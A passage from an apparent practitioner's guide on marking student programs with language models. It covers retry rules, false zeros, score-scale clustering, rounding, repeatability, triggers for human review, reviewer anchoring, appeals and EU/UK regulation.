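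On the computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite failed to mark 14 answers in all five attempts at temperature 0. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, it marked all 14 in every attempt. Chiang and colleagues had avoided temperature 0 because a student who got a badly formatted reply could never have got a better one. A grader can use temperature 0 normally and raise it only for a retry. It can also add a sentence to the second request saying what was wrong with the first reply.

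The software should ask the model again only when a reply fails a check that the teacher set in advance, never because the mark looks too low or too high. The students in Taiwan could keep asking until they liked the mark. About 150 of them mentioned the randomness of the marks in the survey, and one compared it to "spinning a slot machine". If the marks for a piece of work are normally distributed from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, the best of five attempts will be on average about 1.2 marks above the mean, and the best of 80 about 2.4.

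### Why a failed reading must not become a zero

A zero means that a person or a model judged the work to be worth nothing, and an unreadable reply contains no such judgement. Suppose a student gets 9 out of 12 on the first question and 10 out of 12 on the third, but the reply for the second, worth 11 marks, is cut off. If the software stores a zero for the second question, the student gets 19 out of 35, or 54%, despite earning 79% on the two questions that the model marked.

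These failures can affect some students more than others. When Habibullah and colleagues added worked examples to Gemini Flash-Lite's prompt on the machine learning exam, calls for 334 students failed permanently. Human graders had given those students an average of 32.8 marks, compared with 28.0 for the students whose work the model marked. Recording the failed calls as zeros would therefore have hurt the stronger students most.

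A false zero is also hard to spot later because it looks like any other mark. False zeros distort the checks on the grader too. If the average mark on a question is 7 and 3% of the marks are false zeros, the grader appears about 0.2 marks harsher than it is.

The gradebook, or a file kept beside it, should have a separate field that says whether the model marked the work, the student submitted nothing, or the software could not read the model's reply. If the software could not read the reply, the mark should stay blank until a person or a later attempt supplies one. The teacher should check how the gradebook treats blanks, since some gradebooks can count them as zeros in the course total.

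### Models favour certain numbers

Even when the software can read every mark, the choice of scale affects the marks. Models use some numbers much more often than others. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score 15,406 chatbot replies on several scales. A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole marks, but it separated the replies only about as finely as 7 to 12 equally used levels would. That was still two to three times as many effective levels as a scale from 1 to 5 gave.

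*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which used essays from the Thai bar exam, reports an extreme case of clustered marks. The scale allowed half marks, but all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. The model's written legal analyses were coherent, so the explanations didn't reveal the problem. Memon and Mohamed noticed milder clustering in GPT-4, whose marks for short Java programs tended to be 6, 7 or 8 out of 10.

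Changing only the scale can also change the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini score the same answers on 13 scales, then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. Compared with a scale from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the scores on the other scales differed by more than 10 points. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The answers included 175 programs, for which these were the average scores and the share that moved by more than 10 points:

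| Scale | Average after conversion | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 85.1 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 82.9 | 8.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 84.1 | 5.7% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 81.3 | 10.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 79.4 | 19.4% |

Some unusual ranges did far worse. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 91.4% of the programs' scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with only 9.7% on a scale from 1.3 to 2.04. A tendency to choose familiar numbers would explain the difference. If a model gives an excellent program 7 instead of 7.2, the program loses 20 points after conversion, whereas getting 2 instead of 2.04 loses it only about 5.

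A teacher can create a similar problem by making a criterion worth 7.2 marks so that the weights add up to 100. It is safer to have the model mark out of a small whole number and let the software apply the weight.

### Choosing a scale

There is little evidence that a finer scale brings marks closer to human ones. Memon and Mohamed recommend 100 points over 10 because it allows finer distinctions, but their averages, given in the section on rubrics, mostly favour the 10-point scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six general benchmarks, models agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. This result is a reason to test a short scale, although the tasks were not student programs.

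Defining what each mark means probably matters more than how many marks the scale has. In Lin's experiment with school exams, most rubrics described a fixed set of levels for each criterion, and the models had to choose one. The software rounded any mark between levels to the nearest level, so 1.7 and 2.3 would both become 2. Only 1 of 3,456 marks needed rounding. About a quarter of the marks came from questions without defined levels, and excluding those, the rate is about one in 2,600.

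Adding criteria is a better way to get finer totals than adding decimals. The nine-step cricket rubric allows ten different totals, and each mark corresponds to something the student did.

Another approach is to let the model express its uncertainty in the grade itself. Radišić, Popov and Ralević (2025), in *Large Language Model and Fuzzy Metric Integration in Assignment Grading*, asked GPT-5.1 for "fuzzy" grades on C programs worth 20 marks. Each grade consists of four numbers, such as 4.7, 6.7, 8.7 and 11.8. Any mark between the middle two fits the work fully, and the fit falls to nothing at the outer two. The researchers then turned each set of numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* into one mark:

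mark = (*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* + *d*) / 6

In this example the mark is 7.9, while the human grader gave 12. For the median student, the model's mark was 11.4% below the human one with ordinary marks and 33.8% below it with fuzzy grades. A correction that pulled each grade towards the typical poor, good or excellent one reduced the 33.8% gap to 27.2%, but it made some marks worse. One student got 16 from the human grader, 9 from the model's ordinary marking, 4.17 from the fuzzy grade and 1.68 after the correction. The study had only 32 students, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

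### Where fractional marks come from

A mark such as 2.4 out of 5 can arise in several ways:

- **Weighting:** one part of a criterion earns 3 out of 5 and counts for 40%, and the other earns 2 and counts for 60%.
- **Rescaling:** the model gives 48 out of 100, and the software converts it to a mark out of 5.
- **Averaging:** five replies give 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3.
- **Invention:** the model writes 2.4 although the rubric has only whole marks.

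A model trained on the average of two human graders' marks can also give fractional marks, because a program that got 7 from one grader and 8 from the other has a mark of 7.5 in the training data.

The decimals make the marks look more precise than they are. A student with 2.4 seems to have done slightly worse than one with 2.5, even though perhaps nobody saw a difference between their programs. Two human graders often differ by whole marks on the same paper, so a tenth of a mark is too small to mean anything.

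### When to round

Simply removing the decimals can do more damage than keeping them. Suppose a student gets 2.4 out of 5 on each of four criteria, and the pass mark is 50%. The grade depends on when the software rounds:

| Rule | Total out of 20 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 | 48%, fail |
| Round each criterion to a whole mark | 4 × 2 = 8 | 40%, fail |
| Round each criterion to the nearest half mark | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 50%, pass |
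| Round only the total to a whole mark | 9.6 becomes 10 | 50%, pass |

A department could defend any of these rules, but it should choose one before it sees the marks. Otherwise someone may choose the rule that gives the pass rate they want, or two courses may treat the same work differently.

A sensible rule is to accept only the marks that the rubric defines, keep any fractions that come from weighting or averaging, and round once, after converting the total to the scale that students will see. In the last row, rounding the total before the conversion turns 48% into 50%, because one mark out of 20 is worth five percentage points. The rule should also specify whether the pass mark applies to the exact or the rounded total. If it applies to the exact total, rounding can't change who passes, although a student this close to the pass mark is also a good candidate for human review.

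If the model returns a mark that isn't allowed, such as 2.4, the software should treat it as a failed check and ask again. If the software silently rounded 2.4 down to 2 on all four criteria, this student would lose 1.6 marks.

The rule also has to cover exact halves, because programs handle them differently. Python's `round` function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. Common spreadsheet programs round 2.5 up to 3. A grade could therefore change when the teacher exports it between Python and a spreadsheet.

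### Whether the same program gets the same mark twice

To measure repeatability, Habibullah and colleagues had Gemini Flash-Lite mark each answer five times at three temperatures. For each answer, they calculated the standard deviation of the five marks. The last two columns show the median of these figures on each exam:

| Temperature | Computer vision: answers with a standard deviation above 1 mark | Computer vision: median | Machine learning: median |
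|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22.3% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 0.76 | 1.14 |

Marks of 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10 for the same answer have a standard deviation just above 1. The questions on the computer vision exam were worth 11 or 12 marks, so variation of this size could easily affect a grade.

Temperature 0 is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer will get the same mark every time. On the machine learning exam, only 59.3% of the answers got the same mark in all five runs. The researchers also note that GPT-5.5 doesn't repeat its replies exactly at temperature 0, and that Anthropic's current models have no temperature setting. A teacher has to measure repeatability with the model and exam they plan to use.

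In Lin's experiment, 73% of repeated gradings were identical. More reasoning may make repeated marks more consistent. The standard deviation of GPT-5.6 Luna's repeated marks was 8.0% of full marks at low reasoning effort and 3.8% at high effort.

A grader can also give consistent marks that are wrong. *CodEv* (Tseng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on three exercises from an introductory programming course, with 30 students' programs for each. It had each model mark the same work 20 times and measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. Gemma 2 9B had the highest agreement, 0.998, but its marks were off by an average of 12.3 points out of 100, nearly twice GPT-4o's 6.5.

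The published agreement figures also make a single reply look more reliable than it is, because they describe the average of all 20. If *R* is the figure for the average of *k* replies, the figure for one reply is

*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

GPT-4o's 0.989 drops to about 0.82, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.971 drops to about 0.63. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a teacher who plans to ask for one reply per student.

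### What averaging several replies gains

Chiang and colleagues suggest running the grader several times and averaging the marks, which reduces random error but not consistent error. If the random errors have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in the average of *n* replies has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so five replies cut it by more than half. But if the model overlooks the crash on an empty list every time, the average is still three marks too high.

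Steady errors made up by far the larger part of Gemini Flash-Lite's error. On the computer vision exam, the average of five replies was off by 3.51 marks at temperature 0.5 and 3.60 at 0.7. At temperature 0, where all five replies were identical, the error was 3.38, so averaging five replies was no better than making one call at temperature 0. On the machine learning exam, the errors were 7.65, 7.63 and 7.78, so averaging again made almost no difference.

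A standard deviation of 0.65 marks on each of three questions gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the total. If the steady error is typically 3.4 marks, the combined error is √(3.4² + 1.1²), or about 3.6. Averaging even an unlimited number of replies would reduce the typical error only from about 3.6 marks to 3.4.

The method of combining the replies also matters little. Tseng and colleagues tried the average, the median and the most frequent mark of ten replies. GPT-4o's error was 6.69 points out of 100 with the average, 6.44 with the median and 6.30 with the most frequent mark. Llama 3.1 70B's errors were 6.20, 5.81 and 6.30 in the same order.

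Repeated marking is more useful for catching rare errors than for correcting the results of a whole class. Lin found that averaging three gradings changed none of the main results, so a teacher shouldn't expect the class as a whole to look different. But three of the official answers in Lin's experiment got zero on one attempt and full marks on the other two. Averaging gives such an answer two thirds of full marks and taking the median gives it full marks, which makes a big difference to a student who would otherwise get a false zero.

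One reply is enough for most practice work. For marks that count, a department that can afford three replies can take the median for each criterion. The median of an odd number of marks is always one of those marks, so this creates no new fractions. The department should fix the number of replies beforehand and use the same number for every student.

### What to store with the mark

The software should attach each student's identity to the mark, because the model may copy a name or number incorrectly. Alongside the recorded grade, it should save the original reply, the mark for each criterion, the exact total before rounding, the number of attempts, the model and prompt versions, and the temperature. If the department later changes a weight or finds a rounding mistake, it can recalculate every grade from the saved marks without running the model again, which could give some students different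 marks for the same programs.

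## Deciding what a person must review

Tests can't judge variable names, models misread code, and few departments have the staff to check every mark. A sensible approach is to use tests for whatever can be checked by running the code, the model for what tests can't judge, and a person for the rest. For the `average` task, tests decide the 5 marks for a correct mean and the 3 marks for an empty list, and the model judges the variable names, which are worth 2. If a program doesn't compile, no test can run, so the model proposes part marks and a person confirms them. The hard part is deciding which other submissions a person should review.

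### Tests first, then the model

Memon and Mohamed propose a pipeline that starts with unit tests. If a program passes, software records the grade. If it fails, a model marks it by either direct marking or repair, the two methods compared in the section on rubrics. Memon and Mohamed also asked whether a model can reliably identify the submissions that need human review, but they did not answer this question because they left building a flagging system for future work.

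The pipeline also gives the model the programs it is worst at marking. In the experiment, GPT-4 handled syntax errors consistently but had more trouble penalising logic errors, especially repeated or combined ones. It also gave poor programs marks that were too high. Those programs are the most likely to fail the tests, so a teacher who uses this pipeline should have a person check a good share of the failures. Programs that pass also need some checking, because the tests don't measure style.

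Two research groups reported results from courses in 2026. Qiu and colleagues built a system that combined unit tests with a model, but its marks had no correlation with the tutors' marks, so adding tests does not guarantee a usable grader. Hajizada and colleagues graded four assessments in a machine learning course of 24 students. Their software checked the format of each notebook before the deadline but ran no unit tests on the answers. The model read the code together with the results and plots from the student's own run. Staff checked every mark before release, and no student asked for a regrade.

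### What should send a submission to a person

**A test and the model disagree.** If they disagree about the same criterion, at least one of them is wrong. *Large Language Model Performance in Automatic Assessment on an Introductory Programming Course* (Rytilahti, Kaila and Ingman) reports mistakes by both GPT-4o and staff. GPT-4o deducted marks because it wrongly treated the text "+2" as something Python could not convert to a whole number. Running the program would have shown the error. But GPT-4o also flagged functions that ignored their input and changed a variable elsewhere in the program. Staff had missed some of these, and a simple test could miss them too. These examples are a good reason to have a person review such disagreements, but the paper does not measure how many wrong marks this would catch.

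**The explanation and the mark conflict.** Software can easily detect this when the listed marks don't add up to the total. But this trigger misses most of the undeserved zeros described in the section on explanations, because their explanations didn't conflict with the mark.

**The mark is near a grade boundary.** This trigger selects the submissions where an error would matter most, whether or not the mark is wrong. A teacher can use the grader's usual error to decide how wide a band around the boundary to review. On the computer vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash Preview was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35. If its errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 2.1 marks, and a student whose true mark is 4 marks below the pass mark has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing. Reviewing marks within 4 of the boundary on either side would therefore catch most of the errors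 that change a result, but that band covers nearly a quarter of the scale.

**Repeated runs differ.** The best evidence for this trigger comes from a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, had three small models mark 46 students' answers to 130 coding exercises and open questions, 20 times each. They took the most frequent mark as the result and its share of the runs as the certainty. If 14 of the 20 runs gave the same mark, the certainty was 70%. Low certainty was a useful sign that the mark was wrong. When the researchers replaced the low-certainty marks with human ones, accuracy improved, and people spent 40–90% less time than if they had marked everything.

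This trigger can't detect an error that the model makes every time. The number of students it flags also depends heavily on the model. Hajizada and colleagues had four models mark 23 students' homework five times. With GPT-4.1, 15 students got the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 mark. With GPT-5, which does not allow a temperature of 0, only 3 students got the same total every time, and one student's totals differed by 5 marks. If every difference were flagged, a person would have to review the other 20 students' work, so the teacher needs to set a minimum difference.

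**The model reports low confidence.** Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested this signal on science answers, not programs. They had seven open-weights models judge whether each answer met a criterion and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. They also had each model judge each answer five times, and used the share of verdicts that matched the most common one as a second measure of confidence.

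The models' own ratings matched their actual accuracy better than the votes did, and cost a fifth as much. But the ratings were poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right verdict had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the data and the size of the models, compared with 50% by chance. With the larger models, a teacher who wanted 90% accuracy could have accepted without review only 4%, 17% and 31% of the verdicts on the three sets of answers.

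Voting had a similar weakness. All five votes agreed in 89.5% of cases, but about a quarter of all verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote gave a wrong verdict, more than half of the wrong verdicts were unanimous.

A model's confidence is a better guide to what a person must review once it has been adjusted to match how often the model is right. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) made this adjustment and sent the uncertain answers to people. On three sets of short answers, the system marked 35–65% automatically at a level of agreement that the researchers consider expert. A teacher who wants to use confidence should therefore set the threshold using work that people have already marked. If a model nearly always reports 8 or more out of 10, a threshold of 5 would send almost nothing to review.

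### An example with 300 submissions

Suppose 300 students hand in a program worth 10 marks, and the model's mark is wrong by at least one mark for 45 of them. The teacher uses all five triggers, with these invented results:

| Trigger | Submissions flagged | Wrong marks among them |
|---|---|---|
| A test and the model disagree | 24 | 15 |
| The explanation and the mark conflict | 6 | 4 |
| The mark is within 1 of the pass mark | 40 | 7 |
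| Three runs differ by more than 1 mark | 20 | 10 |
| The model reports low confidence | 10 | 3 |
| **At least one of these** | **75** | **27** |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the others because some programs set off several triggers. A person reads 75 programs and finds 27 wrong marks. Of the 225 programs that nobody reads, 18 have wrong marks. At five minutes per program, the review catches 60% of the wrong marks in a little over 6 hours, compared with 25 hours to read all 300 programs.

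The boundary trigger is worth keeping because the 7 wrong marks it found in 40 programs could decide who passes. That is barely more than the 6 we would expect to find by picking 40 programs at random.

Korthals and colleagues chose their certainty threshold with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + unnecessary reviews + errors missed)

In the example, this is 54 / (54 + 48 + 18) = 0.45. The formula gives equal weight to a missed error and an unnecessary review. That may suit weekly homework, but in a final exam a wrong grade does far more harm than taking five minutes of a grader's time. The teacher should then accept more unnecessary reviews than maximizing F1 would produce.

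In a real class, the teacher doesn't know that 18 errors remain, so a person should also mark a random sample of the unflagged programs. A sample of 30 would contain two or three of the errors on average, and it would have about a 7% chance of containing none. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If it contains three wrong marks, the true share of wrong marks among unflagged programs could be from about 2% to 27%. Combining samples from several assignments gives a better estimate, as long as the model and prompt stay the same.

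### Whether more models can replace the person

Rytilahti and colleagues tested a panel of models on an introductory Python course with more than 500 students at the University of Turku in Finland. They had GPT-4o play three members of a review board. A reviewer marked the work, a commenter read the review and could change the mark, and a chairperson read everything and decided. Staff had given each student one mark out of 20 for each week's two tasks. The table shows how often the board's marks matched theirs:

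| Week | Submissions | Reviewer, exact match | Commenter, exact match | Chair, exact match | Reviewer, within 4 marks | Chair, within 4 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 340 | 39.6% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 224 | 35.2% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 173 | 44.5% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The commenter helped in three of the four weeks, while the chair added almost nothing. The board was much better at removing small differences from the human marks than large ones. The share of marks within 4 of the human mark rose by less than 3 percentage points in each of the first three weeks and fell slightly in the fourth. The board left most of the large errors in place, and those are the errors that most need a person's review.

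Using a better model helped more than adding reviewers to the board. On 100 submissions from the first week, a single reviewer using o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, matched the staff's mark 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the full GPT-4o board. Some of the remaining differences were probably human mistakes, since most submissions had been marked by only one member of staff.

All three members of the board used the same model, and the later ones saw the earlier marks. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They took 84 wrong verdicts about which Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities without explanations, was most confident. On the same items, three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Taking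 the middle verdict of a panel was never clearly more accurate than using its best single member. None of the items were programs, and the overlap could be smaller for programs because some errors in them are easier to prove.

A panel of models can still help decide what a person should review. In the Amsterdam study, pooling the three models' marks made the flags more accurate, and 70–90% of the students' final grades then fell within the range of the human graders, though a person had settled the flagged cases. Disagreement between models is a good reason to have a person review the mark, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the mark is right.

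Korthals and colleagues also tried a panel that included GPT-5, and suggest that large reasoning models might make human oversight unnecessary. One course of 46 students is weak evidence for that. A model's accuracy on one of the two exams in the section on human marks poorly predicted its accuracy on the other, so a department would at least have to test the models on its own exam before dropping human oversight.

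### Whether reviewers correct the mark they see

A flag helps only if the reviewer then corrects the mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a school exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The work really deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks, which differed from the fair mark by these averages:

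| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label made the gap 22% larger when the mark was too harsh, but made no clear difference when it was too generous. The effect was strongest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, which is worrying because they are the most likely to adopt such a tool. Among teachers of science, mathematics and computing, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

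For over-marking, the bottom row matters more than the label. The proposed mark was 3 marks too high, and after review the teachers' marks were still almost 2 marks away from the fair mark on average, although they had a list showing that four of the five answers were wrong. The experiment had no group without a proposed mark, so some of the remaining error may come from the teachers' own generosity. Either way, the review removed little more than a third of the error. If reviewers in the example above left a third of the 27 flagged errors uncorrected, 27 of the original 45 errors would remain.

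The simplest remedy is to hide the model's mark until the reviewer has entered one. Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, warns in a working paper on AI in marking (2026) that people may check a mark less well than they would have marked the work themselves. It advises that marking in parallel "avoids anchoring" (both points quoted in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, 2026). The human marks substituted in the Amsterdam study came from graders who were marking the answers themselves rather than checking a model's marks, so the study assumed this kind of independent review. A department that shows reviewers the model's mark should expect smaller gains.

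### Appeals

Students can catch some errors that triggers and reviewers miss. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes an object-oriented programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. Models marked about 850 exam papers from around 100 students, who could object through an online form. For each appeal, the software sent a model the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the objection.

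Students made 185 appeals, and 137 (74%) changed the mark. The average mark of the appealed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. The complaints included zeros for partly correct work and confusion between C++ and Java. We can't conclude that 74% of the appealed marks were wrong, because a model also decided the appeals and could have changed marks in response to confident but mistaken objections. A fairer procedure would be for a person who hasn't seen either mark to run the relevant test and then regrade the disputed criterion.

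We would expect students to contest marks they think are too low, and the low average of the appealed papers fits this. A student whose mark is too high has nothing to gain from an appeal and may not know about the error. A fair appeals process can therefore make marks more generous overall. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 have marks that are 2 too high and another 20 have marks that are 2 too low, so the bias is zero. If 15 of the students with low marks appeal successfully, the bias rises to (20 × 2 − 5 × 2) / 100 = +0.3 marks.

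The number of appeals therefore does not measure over-marking. Hajizada and colleagues' course had no regrade requests, which suggests that marks were not too harsh, but many could still have been too high. Teachers can find out only by checking some of the high marks. When an appeal reveals a general fault, such as a criterion that rejects a valid method, the teacher should also re-mark the work of every student it affected, including those who did not complain.

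### Rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Korthals and colleagues point out that this covers AI grading, which will therefore require human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including education, to 2 December 2027. A university in the EU that sets up a grader now should plan for the oversight duty, since the grader may well still be in use when it starts.

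In England, the rules for school and vocational qualifications are stricter than those for university courses. Ofqual says that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with its regulations. NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, goes further in its guidance *Using AI with confidence*, which says that assessors "must review all submissions in full". Under that rule, an assessor could use triggers to decide what to read first but would still have to read every submission in full.

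Universities set their own marking policies, and the debate in autumn 2026 was partly about appeals. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, from considering complaints about academic judgement. The Office defines this as a matter where an expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe argued in October that universities could lose this protection if a model decides the mark, because a student could ask whether any expert had formed a view of the work. No ruling has yet confirmed this. In a case from July 2025, a student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, but the adjudicator found it reasonable for the university to rely on the marker's own account. That account would be weaker if the marker had only approved a model's mark.

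This is another reason for a university to record who reviewed each mark, what they looked at and whether they marked the work before seeing the model's mark.

### What automated marking saves

The case for automated marking rests on speed, consistency and staff time. Hajizada and colleagues' grader marked a class's homework in less than two minutes for about $2.41, while the instructors estimated that marking it by hand would take around 10 hours. A model is also given the same prompt for every script, whereas most of the human graders at King's College London gave a repeated project different grades. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a class of 50, where reading a 1,500-word essay from each student and writing 200 words of feedback on each adds up to 85,000 words for one assignment.

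Copeland mainly objects that students come to university partly for their teachers' expertise, and lose some of it when a model writes the feedback with little teacher involvement. Distrust is another problem. In the Turkish course, 45% of the 49 students surveyed found the feedback helpful, but 88% opposed using the system again and none thought it better than human marking. The seven students who answered Hajizada and colleagues' survey mildly preferred AI-assisted marking to manual marking. Staff had checked every mark in that course, which may explain their preference, but seven answers are too few to tell.

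Ofqual also objects, in a passage Wonkhe quotes from its paper, that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every answer. This may be slightly too strong, since checking can be quicker than marking from scratch, but the saving depends on how much quicker. Marking the 23 notebooks by hand took 10 hours, or about 26 minutes each. If a careful check takes 10 minutes, checking them all takes nearly 4 hours. Even with the 15 to 30 minutes that staff spent reviewing the rubric, the department saves more than half the time. If a careful check takes 25 minutes, the department saves little or nothing. Hajizada and colleagues did not measure how long their checks took.

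Selective review saves more time, but some errors go unseen. For practice work, where a wrong mark does little harm, a department can reasonably read only the flagged submissions and a small random sample. For a final exam, it would be safer to have people mark everything first without seeing the model's marks, though this saves no time in the first term. The department can then count how many of the model's errors each trigger would have caught before deciding which scripts can go unread next time.
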